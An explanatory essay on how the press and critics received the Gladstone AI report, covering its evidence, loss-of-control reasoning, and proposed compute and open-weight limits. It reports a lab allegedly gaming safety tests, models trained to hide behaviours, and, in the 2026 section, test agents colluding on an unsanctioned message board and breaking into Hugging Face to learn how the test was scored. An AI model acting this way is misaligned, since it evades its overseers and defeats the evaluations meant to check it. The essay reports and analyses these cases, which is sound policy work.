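# Reception and Criticism of the Gladstone AI Report Commissioned by the US State Department

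## What the report said and how it reached the public

The Gladstone report, titled *Defense in Depth*, is a plan for government action to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer and more secure. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote it for the US State Department, delivered it on February 26, 2024 and published it on March 11. Its authors, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, argue that the most capable AI systems could help people carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control. They want the US government to respond with a licensing agency, criminal penalties and international controls. Most people learned of the report through news stories about an "extinction-level threat", usually with the government named in the headline. Some outlets wrongly presented the report as the State Department's own work.

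### The firm and the commission

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had run an AI company that went through the start-up incubator Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was in charge there, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the exclusive by Billy Perrigo that broke the story. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, turned their early doubts into serious concern by convincing them that larger models would keep getting more capable. They left their company, began briefing defense and security officials, and founded Gladstone with Beall, a former Defense Department official. VentureBeat gives the founding year as 2022, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, gives 2021.

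The brothers told Time that officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team should deal with them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the part of the State Department that works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it invited bids for a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

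HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) lists $250,000 in funding for what the bureau expected to be a single award. The bureau posted the notice on October 26 and set a deadline of November 28. Time calls the award a contract, but the listing describes a cooperative agreement, which US law treats as assistance rather than a purchase. The money was to come from the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, whose job includes preventing the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, according to another US State Department funding notice. This probably partly explains why the authors write about AI in the vocabulary of arms control.

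The competition was open to non-profits, universities and companies based in the United States, according to the text of the notice, which Granted AI carries under the same title. Gladstone had briefed the bureau about the danger before competing for the money to assess it, so the commission is weak evidence that the department came to the same worry independently. Gladstone's announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, dates the commission to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The department only asked for proposals that month, and Time dates the commission to November. But Gladstone was right that the bureau sought the assessment before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject.

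The plan took thirteen months to develop. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write in *Defense in Depth* that they drew on conversations with more than 200 people: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, AI safety organizations, security and computing specialists, and formal and informal contacts at the "frontier labs", their term for companies building the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team also held workshops where WMD experts from across the government looked for flaws in the draft. The people consulted did not necessarily endorse the plan, and several of these groups are not AI researchers, but the technology site TweakTown described them as "more than 200 experts in the field".

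### Two risks and five lines of effort

The Gladstone report divides the danger into two categories, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization means people using AI for catastrophic attacks, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks and drone swarms. Loss of control means an AI system escaping human efforts to contain its effects.

Loss of control is the less familiar idea, and the reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows. The frontier labs all say they intend or expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as a system that outperforms humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains. Such a system would be very good at finding ways to reach its goals, and for most goals the effective strategies involve gaining power over its surroundings and not getting switched off. If training has left the system with a goal its makers did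 not intend, it would pursue that goal against their interests, even without being malicious or conscious. VentureBeat quotes the authors calling a misaligned AGI dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer".

According to the report, competition makes both risks worse because the first company to reach AGI can expect most of the profit, which gives every company a reason to put speed ahead of safety. The spread of the technology also increases both risks, whether developers release powerful models openly or a foreign power steals one from a poorly guarded American lab.

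Harris and colleagues group their recommendations into five "lines of effort", ordered so that quick measures by the executive branch allow time for legislation, and domestic law comes before treaties. The first line sets interim safeguards for the next one to three years. An "AI Observatory" would track the field for the government, a task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers, and export controls would cover the advanced AI supply chain. The second would prepare the government through training for officials, a system of warning signs for AI incidents, and contingency plans for particular scenarios. Time noted in passing that Gladstone's own business is briefing officials on AI. The third line is public funding for safety research and technical standards, including work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

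The fourth line is central to the plan and would require Congress to act. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and license the development and deployment of advanced systems. Developers and others along the supply chain would face civil and criminal liability for harm, and the law would define emergency powers for dangerous, fast-moving incidents. The fifth line would extend these measures abroad through international law, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and joint controls with allies on the AI supply chain.

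Two proposals drew most of the later anger. As Time reported the first, Congress should make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The new agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The second proposal concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who has them to run and modify the model. Under this proposal, the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations.

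### The headlines and the text

Perrigo had obtained the report before its release, and his article appeared on release day. He wrote in his first sentence that AI could "in the worst case" endanger the human species, but the headline stated the threat without that qualification. Further down, he was careful to present the GPT-4 threshold only as an example, and he quoted Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought the government "extremely unlikely" to adopt a ban on large training runs. A companion story in Time, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, covered the private worries of lab staff.

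CNN followed the next day with Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, which said the report "flatly states" that the most advanced systems could, in a worst case, pose an extinction-level threat to humans. "Flatly" is an odd word for a claim about what could happen in a worst case.

Time and CNN both quote the phrase as the report's own, but its tone is hard to find in the thirteen-page executive summary, the part that anyone could download. "Extinction" appears there in a footnote that defines catastrophic risks as running "up to and including" events that would lead to human extinction, and in the title of a cited news article. "Extinction-level" and "decisively" do not appear. The summary opens with the "great opportunities" of AI before it turns to "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks. It calls the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain"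 and allows that some of its recommendations "may be flawed". The footnote does include extinction in the range of feared outcomes, but the journalists chose to lead with it.

Smaller outlets shortened the report's claims further. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), from the insurance trade press, said in the rest of its headline that AI "is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction". The report referred to new categories of *risk*, and the headline omitted both that word and the suffix "-like". Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of ‘uncontrollable’ systems turning on humans* opened by saying that AI could lead to human extinction "through weaponization and loss of control", which combines the footnote with the summary's main argument.

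Political outlets mostly agreed that the report's warnings were alarming but disagreed about whom to blame. Common Dreams, a progressive site, relied heavily on Time's coverage and added that many AI companies "are not acting responsibly" and that generative AI spreads climate disinformation. On the right, Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* drew on the Fox Business story and doubted the proposed remedies. Its writer thought China and Russia would ignore any international rules, and he would not trust most people in Washington "to manage a lemonade stand", let alone a new AI agency. He was undecided about the danger and wondered whether it would turn out like the Y2K bug.

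The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* criticized the report's authors and their circle. It opened with "new age ideologues" who believe that AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity", and presented the report as a sign of their growing influence. This describes the report poorly, because its argument about loss of control depends on AI's competence rather than consciousness. The Daily Beast also wrote that the report had declared AI an existential threat "akin to nuclear weapons". The authors made a narrower comparison, writing that advanced AI could destabilize global security in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons", meaning arms races, accidents and conflict between states.

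### Commissioned is not endorsed

The State Department paid for the Gladstone report, but there is no record that it agreed with the report or made it policy. The report states on its first page that its authors are responsible for the contents and that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government.

News outlets varied in how accurately they described the State Department's role. Time wrote "Government-Commissioned Report", CNN "State Dept.-commissioned report" and Fox Business "US-funded report", all of which are accurate. Hot Air shortened it to "Govt. Report". The Daily Beast began with a "State Department funded report" and ended with "the State Department report". The radio station WIOD was the least accurate of these. Its *State Dept* (2024) attributed the warning to the department itself and wrongly said the department had compiled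 the report with the help of outside experts.

The department did little to correct the impression at first. It did not respond to several requests for comment from Time, or to a question about whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list. 9News' *AI Could Pose ‘Extinction-level’ Threat to Humans and the US Must Intervene*, which looks like an earlier version of Egan's story, also records no reply and refers cautiously to a report that "its authors said" the department had commissioned. By the time of Egan's fuller version, an official had confirmed that the department commissioned the report, explaining that the department constantly assesses how AI affects its work of protecting US interests. The official stressed that the report did not represent the views of the US government.

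The report's proposed ban was not the government's position. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson responded to CNN by praising President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Her quoted remarks did not address the Gladstone proposals. Allen told Time that under the policy then in force, developers faced extra transparency, monitoring and regulatory requirements above certain compute thresholds, but no amount of compute made a training run illegal.

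### Who had read it

Few of the people who reacted in the first days had the full text. Gladstone put the executive summary online and sent out the full report on request. Sources differ on its length. Time gives 247 pages for the version delivered to the department, while Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, counted 284, or 161 without the references and acknowledgments. Covarrubias (2024), in *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day of publication, called the report detailed and concrete after reading the summary and skimming the rest. The next day another user, Wei Dai, uploaded the full text so that people would not have to wait for Gladstone's email.

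The delay mattered because the summary omits the proposed bans on training above a compute threshold and on publishing model weights. It does describe a licensing agency, and it lists "open-access AI models" among the things that make the technology hard to contain. Anyone who downloaded it to check Time's most startling claims could neither confirm them nor find the reasoning behind them. The early debate therefore relied largely on Time's paraphrase. Allen was responding to a summary that Time had given him. Fox Business credited Time for the two proposals, and Hot Air got its account of the proposed agency's powers third-hand, from Fox Business.

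Some of the report's details changed in news coverage. TweakTown reported that the government would limit how much computing power a developer could have at one time, and that companies would need permission to train any new model. Time reported that the limit applied to the computing power used in training, and that only frontier companies training or deploying models above a threshold would need permission.

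Even having the full text did not always prevent misunderstanding. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asked Gladstone for a copy and worked through it section by section. He still mistook its numerical thresholds for recommendations until a reply on the authors' behalf told him they were only examples.

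## The charge of alarmism and the quality of the evidence

Critics called the Gladstone report hype, silly or unscientific, usually in a few words on social media. They made four separate complaints: that the authors had little evidence, that the danger depends on a technology that did not exist (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), that the authors overlooked the harm AI was already doing, and that they had reached their conclusions before they started. The complaint about evidence is the best justified. The complaint about AGI has become much weaker since 2024. The other two were never good reasons to reject the report's conclusions, although the authors' prior views affect how far a reader should trust their choice of evidence.

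### The survey of five to ten people

The easiest target was a set of risk estimates that Gladstone collected privately in December 2023, when it asked some researchers at frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Egan, Gladstone itself noted that these estimates were informal and probably quite biased. Krietzberg adds in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the financial news site TheStreet, that Edouard Harris later put the number of people surveyed at only "5-10". Harris called the 20% answer "slightly more anomalous" but said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case".

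A sample this small cannot represent labs that employed thousands of people between them. Even a random sample of ten people would miss a view held by one employee in ten about 35% of the time, and a random sample of five would miss it 59% of the time. Gladstone instead asked people it had access to who were willing to talk quietly to a firm writing about catastrophic risk, and such people are probably more worried than their colleagues. The range of 4% to 20% also gives only the lowest and highest answers, so nearly everyone could have answered 5%. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but pointed to a post that he said summed up his view. A commenter under that post had said that a Twitter poll would give more representative data. The criticism was fair, although Twitter polls also have selection problems.

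It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. By Egan's account, they were asked about an incident that could have global and irreversible effects. In the thread that *On the Gladstone Report* quotes, Edouard Harris described it as the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024, so the catastrophe itself could come years later. Neither version mentions extinction. Mowshowitz remarked that who wins an election might count as a global and irreversible effect. He considered the numbers absurdly high as odds of an existential disaster within one year, but thought the low end reasonable for a catastrophe as Anthropic defines it, with at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. A reader who saw the figure under a headline about an "extinction-level" threat could easily have taken it for the odds of human extinction.

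No AI catastrophe happened in 2024, but that does not settle whether the warnings were alarmist. A 20% chance of catastrophe leaves an 80% chance of none, and nobody can check whether the world was "on a path" to one by the end of the year.

A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts is much better evidence than Gladstone's poll of whether concern about extinction was common in the field. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems, according to Fortune (2026). Like the answers to Gladstone's poll, these were only opinions, but they came from hundreds of people who were asked about a specific outcome and were not the pollsters' confidential contacts.

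### Anonymous testimony from the labs

Gladstone also collected stories from inside the labs, and Time's companion article is built around them. One employee described a lab that did not want to slow down, and Gladstone called that lab's approach to safety "lax". Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI, which the lab expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately thought that a skilled attacker could steal their models. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests by tuning models to pass them. Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that staff at another lab joked that their poor security did more to advance AI in hostile countries than those countries did themselves.

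Gladstone did not name these people or their labs. Jeremie Harris gave a reasonable explanation, that many of them feared losing their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. In June, he told The Washington Times (2024) about lab staff working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks, but the team still would not tie problems to particular companies. Without names, outsiders cannot check the stories and the labs cannot really answer them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Time.

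How much the anonymity matters depends on the claim. A single honest witness is enough to establish that one lab was gaming its safety tests, but a claim about what "many" staff believed needs a count, and neither Time nor Gladstone's public statements gave one. Jeremie Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers". Collecting concerns is a good way to learn what might be wrong at the labs, but it is unreliable for estimating how common the problems are, because contented employees have none to report.

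He told GZERO Media that the team also sought out skeptics, along with executives, policy staff and people working on capabilities, and that it had already spoken personally to many of the field's main contributors. This makes the full group of 200 broader than the critics assumed, but that breadth does not help much if readers cannot tell how many of the 200 agreed with the worried ones. Mowshowitz noted that the report's central passage on weak safeguards at the labs rests on three people, who could be the three most worried of the 200. He wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their lab was unprepared.

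The Gladstone AI report advises regulators not to rely heavily on safety tests, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has none. This argument does not depend on what anyone told Gladstone in confidence. The report adds that a developer who knows the questions can adjust a model to pass, and that it is easier to teach a model to hide a behavior than to remove the behavior.

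### A danger that depended on AGI

Krietzberg calls the reliance on AGI the report's "glaring hole", and he has a point about the half that deals with loss of control. The report described AGI as the "primary driver of catastrophic risk from loss of control", and no such system existed in March 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said publicly that AGI could arrive by 2028. The report acknowledged that such companies may have reasons to exaggerate, and that regulation could do harm if progress was slower than expected.

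The Gladstone report acknowledges that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would be dangerous, or that it would be safe. It relies instead on theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and admits that this method has "significant limitations". Jeremie Harris sounded more confident when he told CNN that a "growing body of evidence", including research from leading AI conferences, suggested that AI systems above a certain level of capability could become uncontrollable. Both statements can be true, since experiments on today's systems may tell us something about later ones, but Harris's did not make clear how indirect the evidence was.

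Of the fourteen references in the executive summary of the report by Harris and colleagues, five are news articles, six are statements by AI companies or their leaders, and two point to an earlier Gladstone document. The only research paper is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, which proves that in many simplified environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep one's options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. This supports the report's reasoning about power-seeking, but the proof is about perfectly optimal strategies, which training does not necessarily produce. Summaries do not usually set out the evidence, but Krietzberg read the full text and complained that it claimed evidence for uncontrollable AI without exploring it. Mowshowitz found that the section on the degree of risk referred readers elsewhere for the arguments.

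It would be unfair to fault the report for lacking direct evidence about a machine that nobody has built. A more serious version of the objection is that AGI is too speculative to plan around. David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he thought AGI was "a long way off". AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) goes further, arguing that the mythology of AGI hides how shallow today's models are, and that its promoters can dismiss those models' persistent flaws because AGI will by definition be something wholly new.

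These criticisms do not apply to the half of the report about weaponization, because a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers without outperforming humans at everything else.

### Present harms

Krietzberg also faulted the Gladstone report for ignoring the harm that AI already does. He quoted two prominent critics of talk about AI doom, though neither was responding to the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said the year before that "there's no science in X risk" and that concrete present harms should come first. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, had told the New Yorker that the same people alternate between selling AGI utopia and AGI doom.

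Bader, who was talking about the report itself, saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He wanted people to keep sight of algorithmic bias, deepfakes, disinformation, cyberattacks and the problems of self-driving cars. He also took the national security risks seriously, liked the idea of securing the AI supply chain, and thought the report's five lines of effort offered good ways forward. He mainly doubted that any government could control AI through laws, and he expected international rules to be especially hard to write.

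According to Mowshowitz, the Gladstone AI report anticipated the objection that it ignores other AI harms. It argues that governments can and should deal with both kinds of harm, giving catastrophic risks attention in proportion to the threat. It also lists other categories of AI risk, calls them important and explains that it will not address them, so "ignoring" is too strong a word. The report was commissioned by a nonproliferation bureau, which would not be expected to fund research on problems such as biased hiring software.

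This answer works as a defense of the report's scope, but it is less convincing as a description of Washington, where officials have limited time and money. The Daily Beast noted that Senator Chuck Schumer had promised $10 million to the government's new AI Safety Institute while its parent agency was struggling for funds. But that does not show that funding the institute reduced work on present harms. To support their objection, critics would need a case where attention to catastrophic risk displaced such work, and the ones quoted here did not offer one.

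### Were the authors neutral?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had called the "paperclip maximizer" "a very deep and interesting question" on LessWrong, an online forum known for discussions of AI risk. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into raw material. Harris's quoted remark does not show that he expected this to happen.

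The Daily Beast's opinion piece went further and linked the report to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. It cited the resemblance between their proposals, Harris's years on LessWrong, and his past collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist. The article conceded that the nature of the collaboration was unclear, and Harris did not respond when asked about it. He had denied being an effective altruist, but the article suggested that many people avoid the label because of the movement's ties to the disgraced crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. That reasoning leaves Harris with no obvious way to rebut the charge.

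Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no affiliation with any organization that had a vested interest in the outcome. Neither Weiss-Blatt nor The Daily Beast produced evidence to the contrary. Some critics had interests of their own, since Gomez and William Falcon both run AI companies. Falcon dismissed the warning about open-source AI as a "very silly claim".

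Edouard Harris's statement that the team started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" is harder to accept. He and his brother founded Gladstone because they were already worried about AI. People with settled views can do honest research, but their views matter when readers have to take their word for something, such as which researchers they polled and which anecdotes they picked. Readers have to take much of the report's new information on trust in this way.

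Mark Beall's move into politics gave critics a stronger argument. He was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, then left to found Americans for AI Safety with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant. The group was a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched on March 11, the day Gladstone published the report. Beall called it bipartisan, and it aimed to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to get legislation passed by the end of the year. The group told Time that it planned to raise millions of dollars, but did not disclose its funding commitments.

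The Daily Beast concluded that the report seemed to have doubled as promotion for the PAC. Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the PAC entirely independently and that Gladstone had no part in decisions about its timing. This may well be true, but Beall had co-written the report and presumably knew when it was coming out, so he could have picked the date himself. He openly connected the two, telling VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service" and that "now, the real work begins". It looks bad for someone who co-wrote a supposedly neutral study to start campaigning for AI legislation on the day of its release, but that has no bearing on whether the study is right.

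### What the defenders defended

Most of the report's defenders praised its urgency without addressing its evidence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", although the government had only funded a study through one bureau. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of the nonprofit Fairly Trained, called the report "extremely important" because it recommended that the government act fast. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, posted on publication day that a report commissioned by the US government had "identified" national security risks, including an extinction-level threat. Common Dreams (2024) embedded the post in its story. The word "identified" implies that Gladstone had discovered a danger, but Gladstone had argued only that one was possible.

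Mowshowitz engaged with the evidence. He mostly agreed with the report's picture of the labs and the dangers, but he had agreed with it before he read the report. He thought the report was good work if the government's backing helped newcomers take the arguments seriously, but a failure for "an already informed skeptic". The report addresses the view that there is nothing to worry about by citing two eminent researchers who hold it, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and answering that many other mainstream researchers disagree. This gives a reader who already knew about the disagreement no reason to change their mind. Mowshowitz even thought the report understated the problem, because it considers loss of control only as a result of failed alignment. In his view, competition could also lead people to hand over power to AI systems deliberately. His criticism of the report's evidence is more damaging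 than the mockery on X because he shared the concerns it raises.

### What the events of 2026 change

Surveys have improved since Gladstone's poll. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts to evaluate 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarizes their answers as a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents a survey of national security professionals, done with support from the Future of Life Institute. A majority said the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a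 letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The kind of worry Gladstone heard in private is now common and public. This does not validate the 4% to 20% figure, because later evidence doesn't show what lab staff thought in December 2023.

More direct evidence emerged the same month, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models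 in such tests.

The break-in supports what the lab employee told Gladstone about poor containment, even though that person was worried about a future AGI. It also weakens the AGI objection, since the agents got out and did damage whether or not they counted as AGI. On a small scale, it fits the report's theory of loss of control, because the agents pursued a goal by a harmful route that their makers had not intended. But the report's full scenario is a system that escapes *all* human efforts to contain it, and in July 2026 people noticed, investigated and paused. Whether a more capable system would persistently seek power and defeat attempts to shut it down is still untested, and so is the claim about extinction.

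The evidence on weaponization has also grown. Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to attack 30 organizations around the world, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value. This confirms the warning that people would use AI for serious cyberattacks. But the attacks were far less severe than the scenario Egan quotes from Gladstone, in which someone types one command and an AI crashes the North American electric grid, and they provide no evidence about the warnings of biological and chemical attacks.

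## The proposed limits on computing power and open weights

The example rules in the Gladstone report would have made it illegal to train GPT-4, a model OpenAI was already selling. The authors replied that their numbers were only illustrations, which is true but answers only part of the criticism. They had a better case for restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because safeguards on such models are easy to remove and nobody can undo a release. But critics correctly predicted that open models would follow closely behind closed ones and that American law could not prevent it.

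### The four tiers

The example scheme sorts models into four tiers, mainly by training compute. It places few restrictions on developers of Tier 1 models, which fall below 10²³ FLOP, because Gladstone AI thought only a small part of AI work carried catastrophic risk and wanted the rest to proceed freely.

Tier 2 starts at 10²³ FLOP. Developers at this level have to test their model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine. A model that scores 70% counts as Tier 3 even if its compute is below the Tier 3 threshold.

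Tier 3 otherwise starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer needs a government license and has to keep the weights secure, which rules out publishing them. The Gladstone AI report calls a leak at this level "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". A developer with a smaller model could volunteer for Tier 3 to gain protection from strict liability for any harm the model did.

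Tier 4 starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Gladstone AI report proposes a ban on training models this large because of the risk of losing control of them, which it considers too high. According to Time, the ban was also meant to "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers". The new agency could raise the limit once developers had shown that the best existing models were safe, or lower it if those models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

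Harris and colleagues weigh such limits in terms of "AI breakout timelines", meaning how long an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current state of the art. The idea resembles nuclear breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The target in the example regime is 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions, which would give the government time to notice and respond.

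This is a very demanding target. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in early 2024, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a real training run, so about 1,100 of them could repeat that training in 18 months. Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024, enough in theory to repeat it in under two days. A legal limit on training runs cannot by itself make training take longer, because someone willing to break the law could use the same chips. The plan therefore also relies on controlling hardware. According to Time, the Gladstone report recommends that the government consider tying chip export licenses to on-chip technology that can reveal large training runs.

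### Where real models fall

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. The figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is an outside estimate that Mowshowitz took from the forecasting site Metaculus. For models whose makers disclose more, a standard rule of thumb is that training compute equals about six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

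Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. It trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

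| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Example tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Open | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Open | 3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Closed | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Open | 4 |

GPT-4 exceeds the example limit by a factor of two. Mowshowitz also put Google's Gemini Ultra in Tier 4, along with Inflection-2 (just barely) and presumably Anthropic's Claude 3. Time had reported that the example limit could sit "just above" GPT-4 and Gemini, which is milder than the example in the full text. The report may have used a lower estimate of GPT-4's compute.

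Llama 2 70B, which scored 68.9% on MMLU, falls just within Tier 2. Anyone who raised that score by just over one percentage point with a little more training would have had a Tier 3 model and could not have published it. The example rules would also have barred Meta from training or releasing Llama 3.1 405B, which came out four months after the Gladstone report.

A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would also either force existing models off the market or give them what Mowshowitz called "a permanent monopoly", and he wanted neither outcome.

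### The dispute over the thresholds

Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, commented on the scheme on social media, and Mowshowitz praised him for reading the report. Brooks was also the contact for the company's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the Commerce Department that cites the Gladstone report in a footnote. The submission presents the 70% MMLU threshold and the ban at 10²⁵ as Gladstone's actual proposals, and estimates that the MMLU rule would have covered at least 250 open models.

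Mowshowitz liked the tiers but thought the example thresholds were far too low. He would have started Tier 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP and Tier 3 no lower than 10²⁵, more likely at 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's executive order already required companies to report. The lowest ban he would consider proposing was at 10²⁷, a hundred times Gladstone's example, and he thought 10²⁸ more likely. He saw no practical way to delay the general availability of GPT-4-level models for long. He also expected the example thresholds to drive development overseas, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China.

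Edouard Harris replied in the comments under Mowshowitz's post that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". They were meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the principles the report recommends. He said the field was changing so fast that any specific number might soon be out of date, and added that the same correction applied to most of Brooks's commentary.

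Harris was right about the text. Even in the executive summary, Gladstone calls the scheme an "example regulatory regime" and expects regulators to set their own thresholds. Stability AI was therefore wrong to tell the Commerce Department that Gladstone had proposed a ban at 10²⁵.

But Harris's reply does not justify the example. By his own account, the numbers show the result of applying the recommended principles. If those principles led to a ban on products that people were already using in early 2024, either the principles or the assumptions behind the calculation were too strict. A regulator who followed the same method would have the same problem. Mowshowitz added that people will inevitably treat an example as a proposal, so authors should use numbers they would pick today. The report also recommended that Congress ban training above some level, so calling the numbers examples does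 not answer people who object to any such ban.

Others have attached milder rules to the same threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify regulators and test the models, and ControlAI has proposed a training license at that level.

### Better algorithms weaken compute limits

Stability AI called compute thresholds "coarse proxies for risk", since they measure what went into a model rather than what it can do. The Gladstone report, as quoted in Time, concedes that developers can get the same capabilities from less compute as algorithms improve, and that it might eventually become impractical to contain advanced AI by limiting compute.

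Stability AI cited research showing that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken less than 10²⁵ FLOP within a year of its release and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ after 21 months. DeepSeek-V3, released at the 21-month mark, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 88.5% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The close match between projected and actual compute is partly luck, because GPT-4's compute is an estimate and one exam is a crude comparison. Still, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not have kept AI below GPT-4's level for long.

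The Gladstone AI report suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but it acknowledged that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable. According to Mowshowitz, it mentions FlashAttention, a faster way to run a core step in language models, as an example of important research from outside the major labs. Controlling such work would mean censoring university computer science. A cap on compute would also give every developer a new reason to look for more efficient methods.

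Developers can also get around the limit through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. The Gladstone report warned about this. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A fixed threshold also applies to more models every year. The research group Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers an alternative that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once much larger ones existed.

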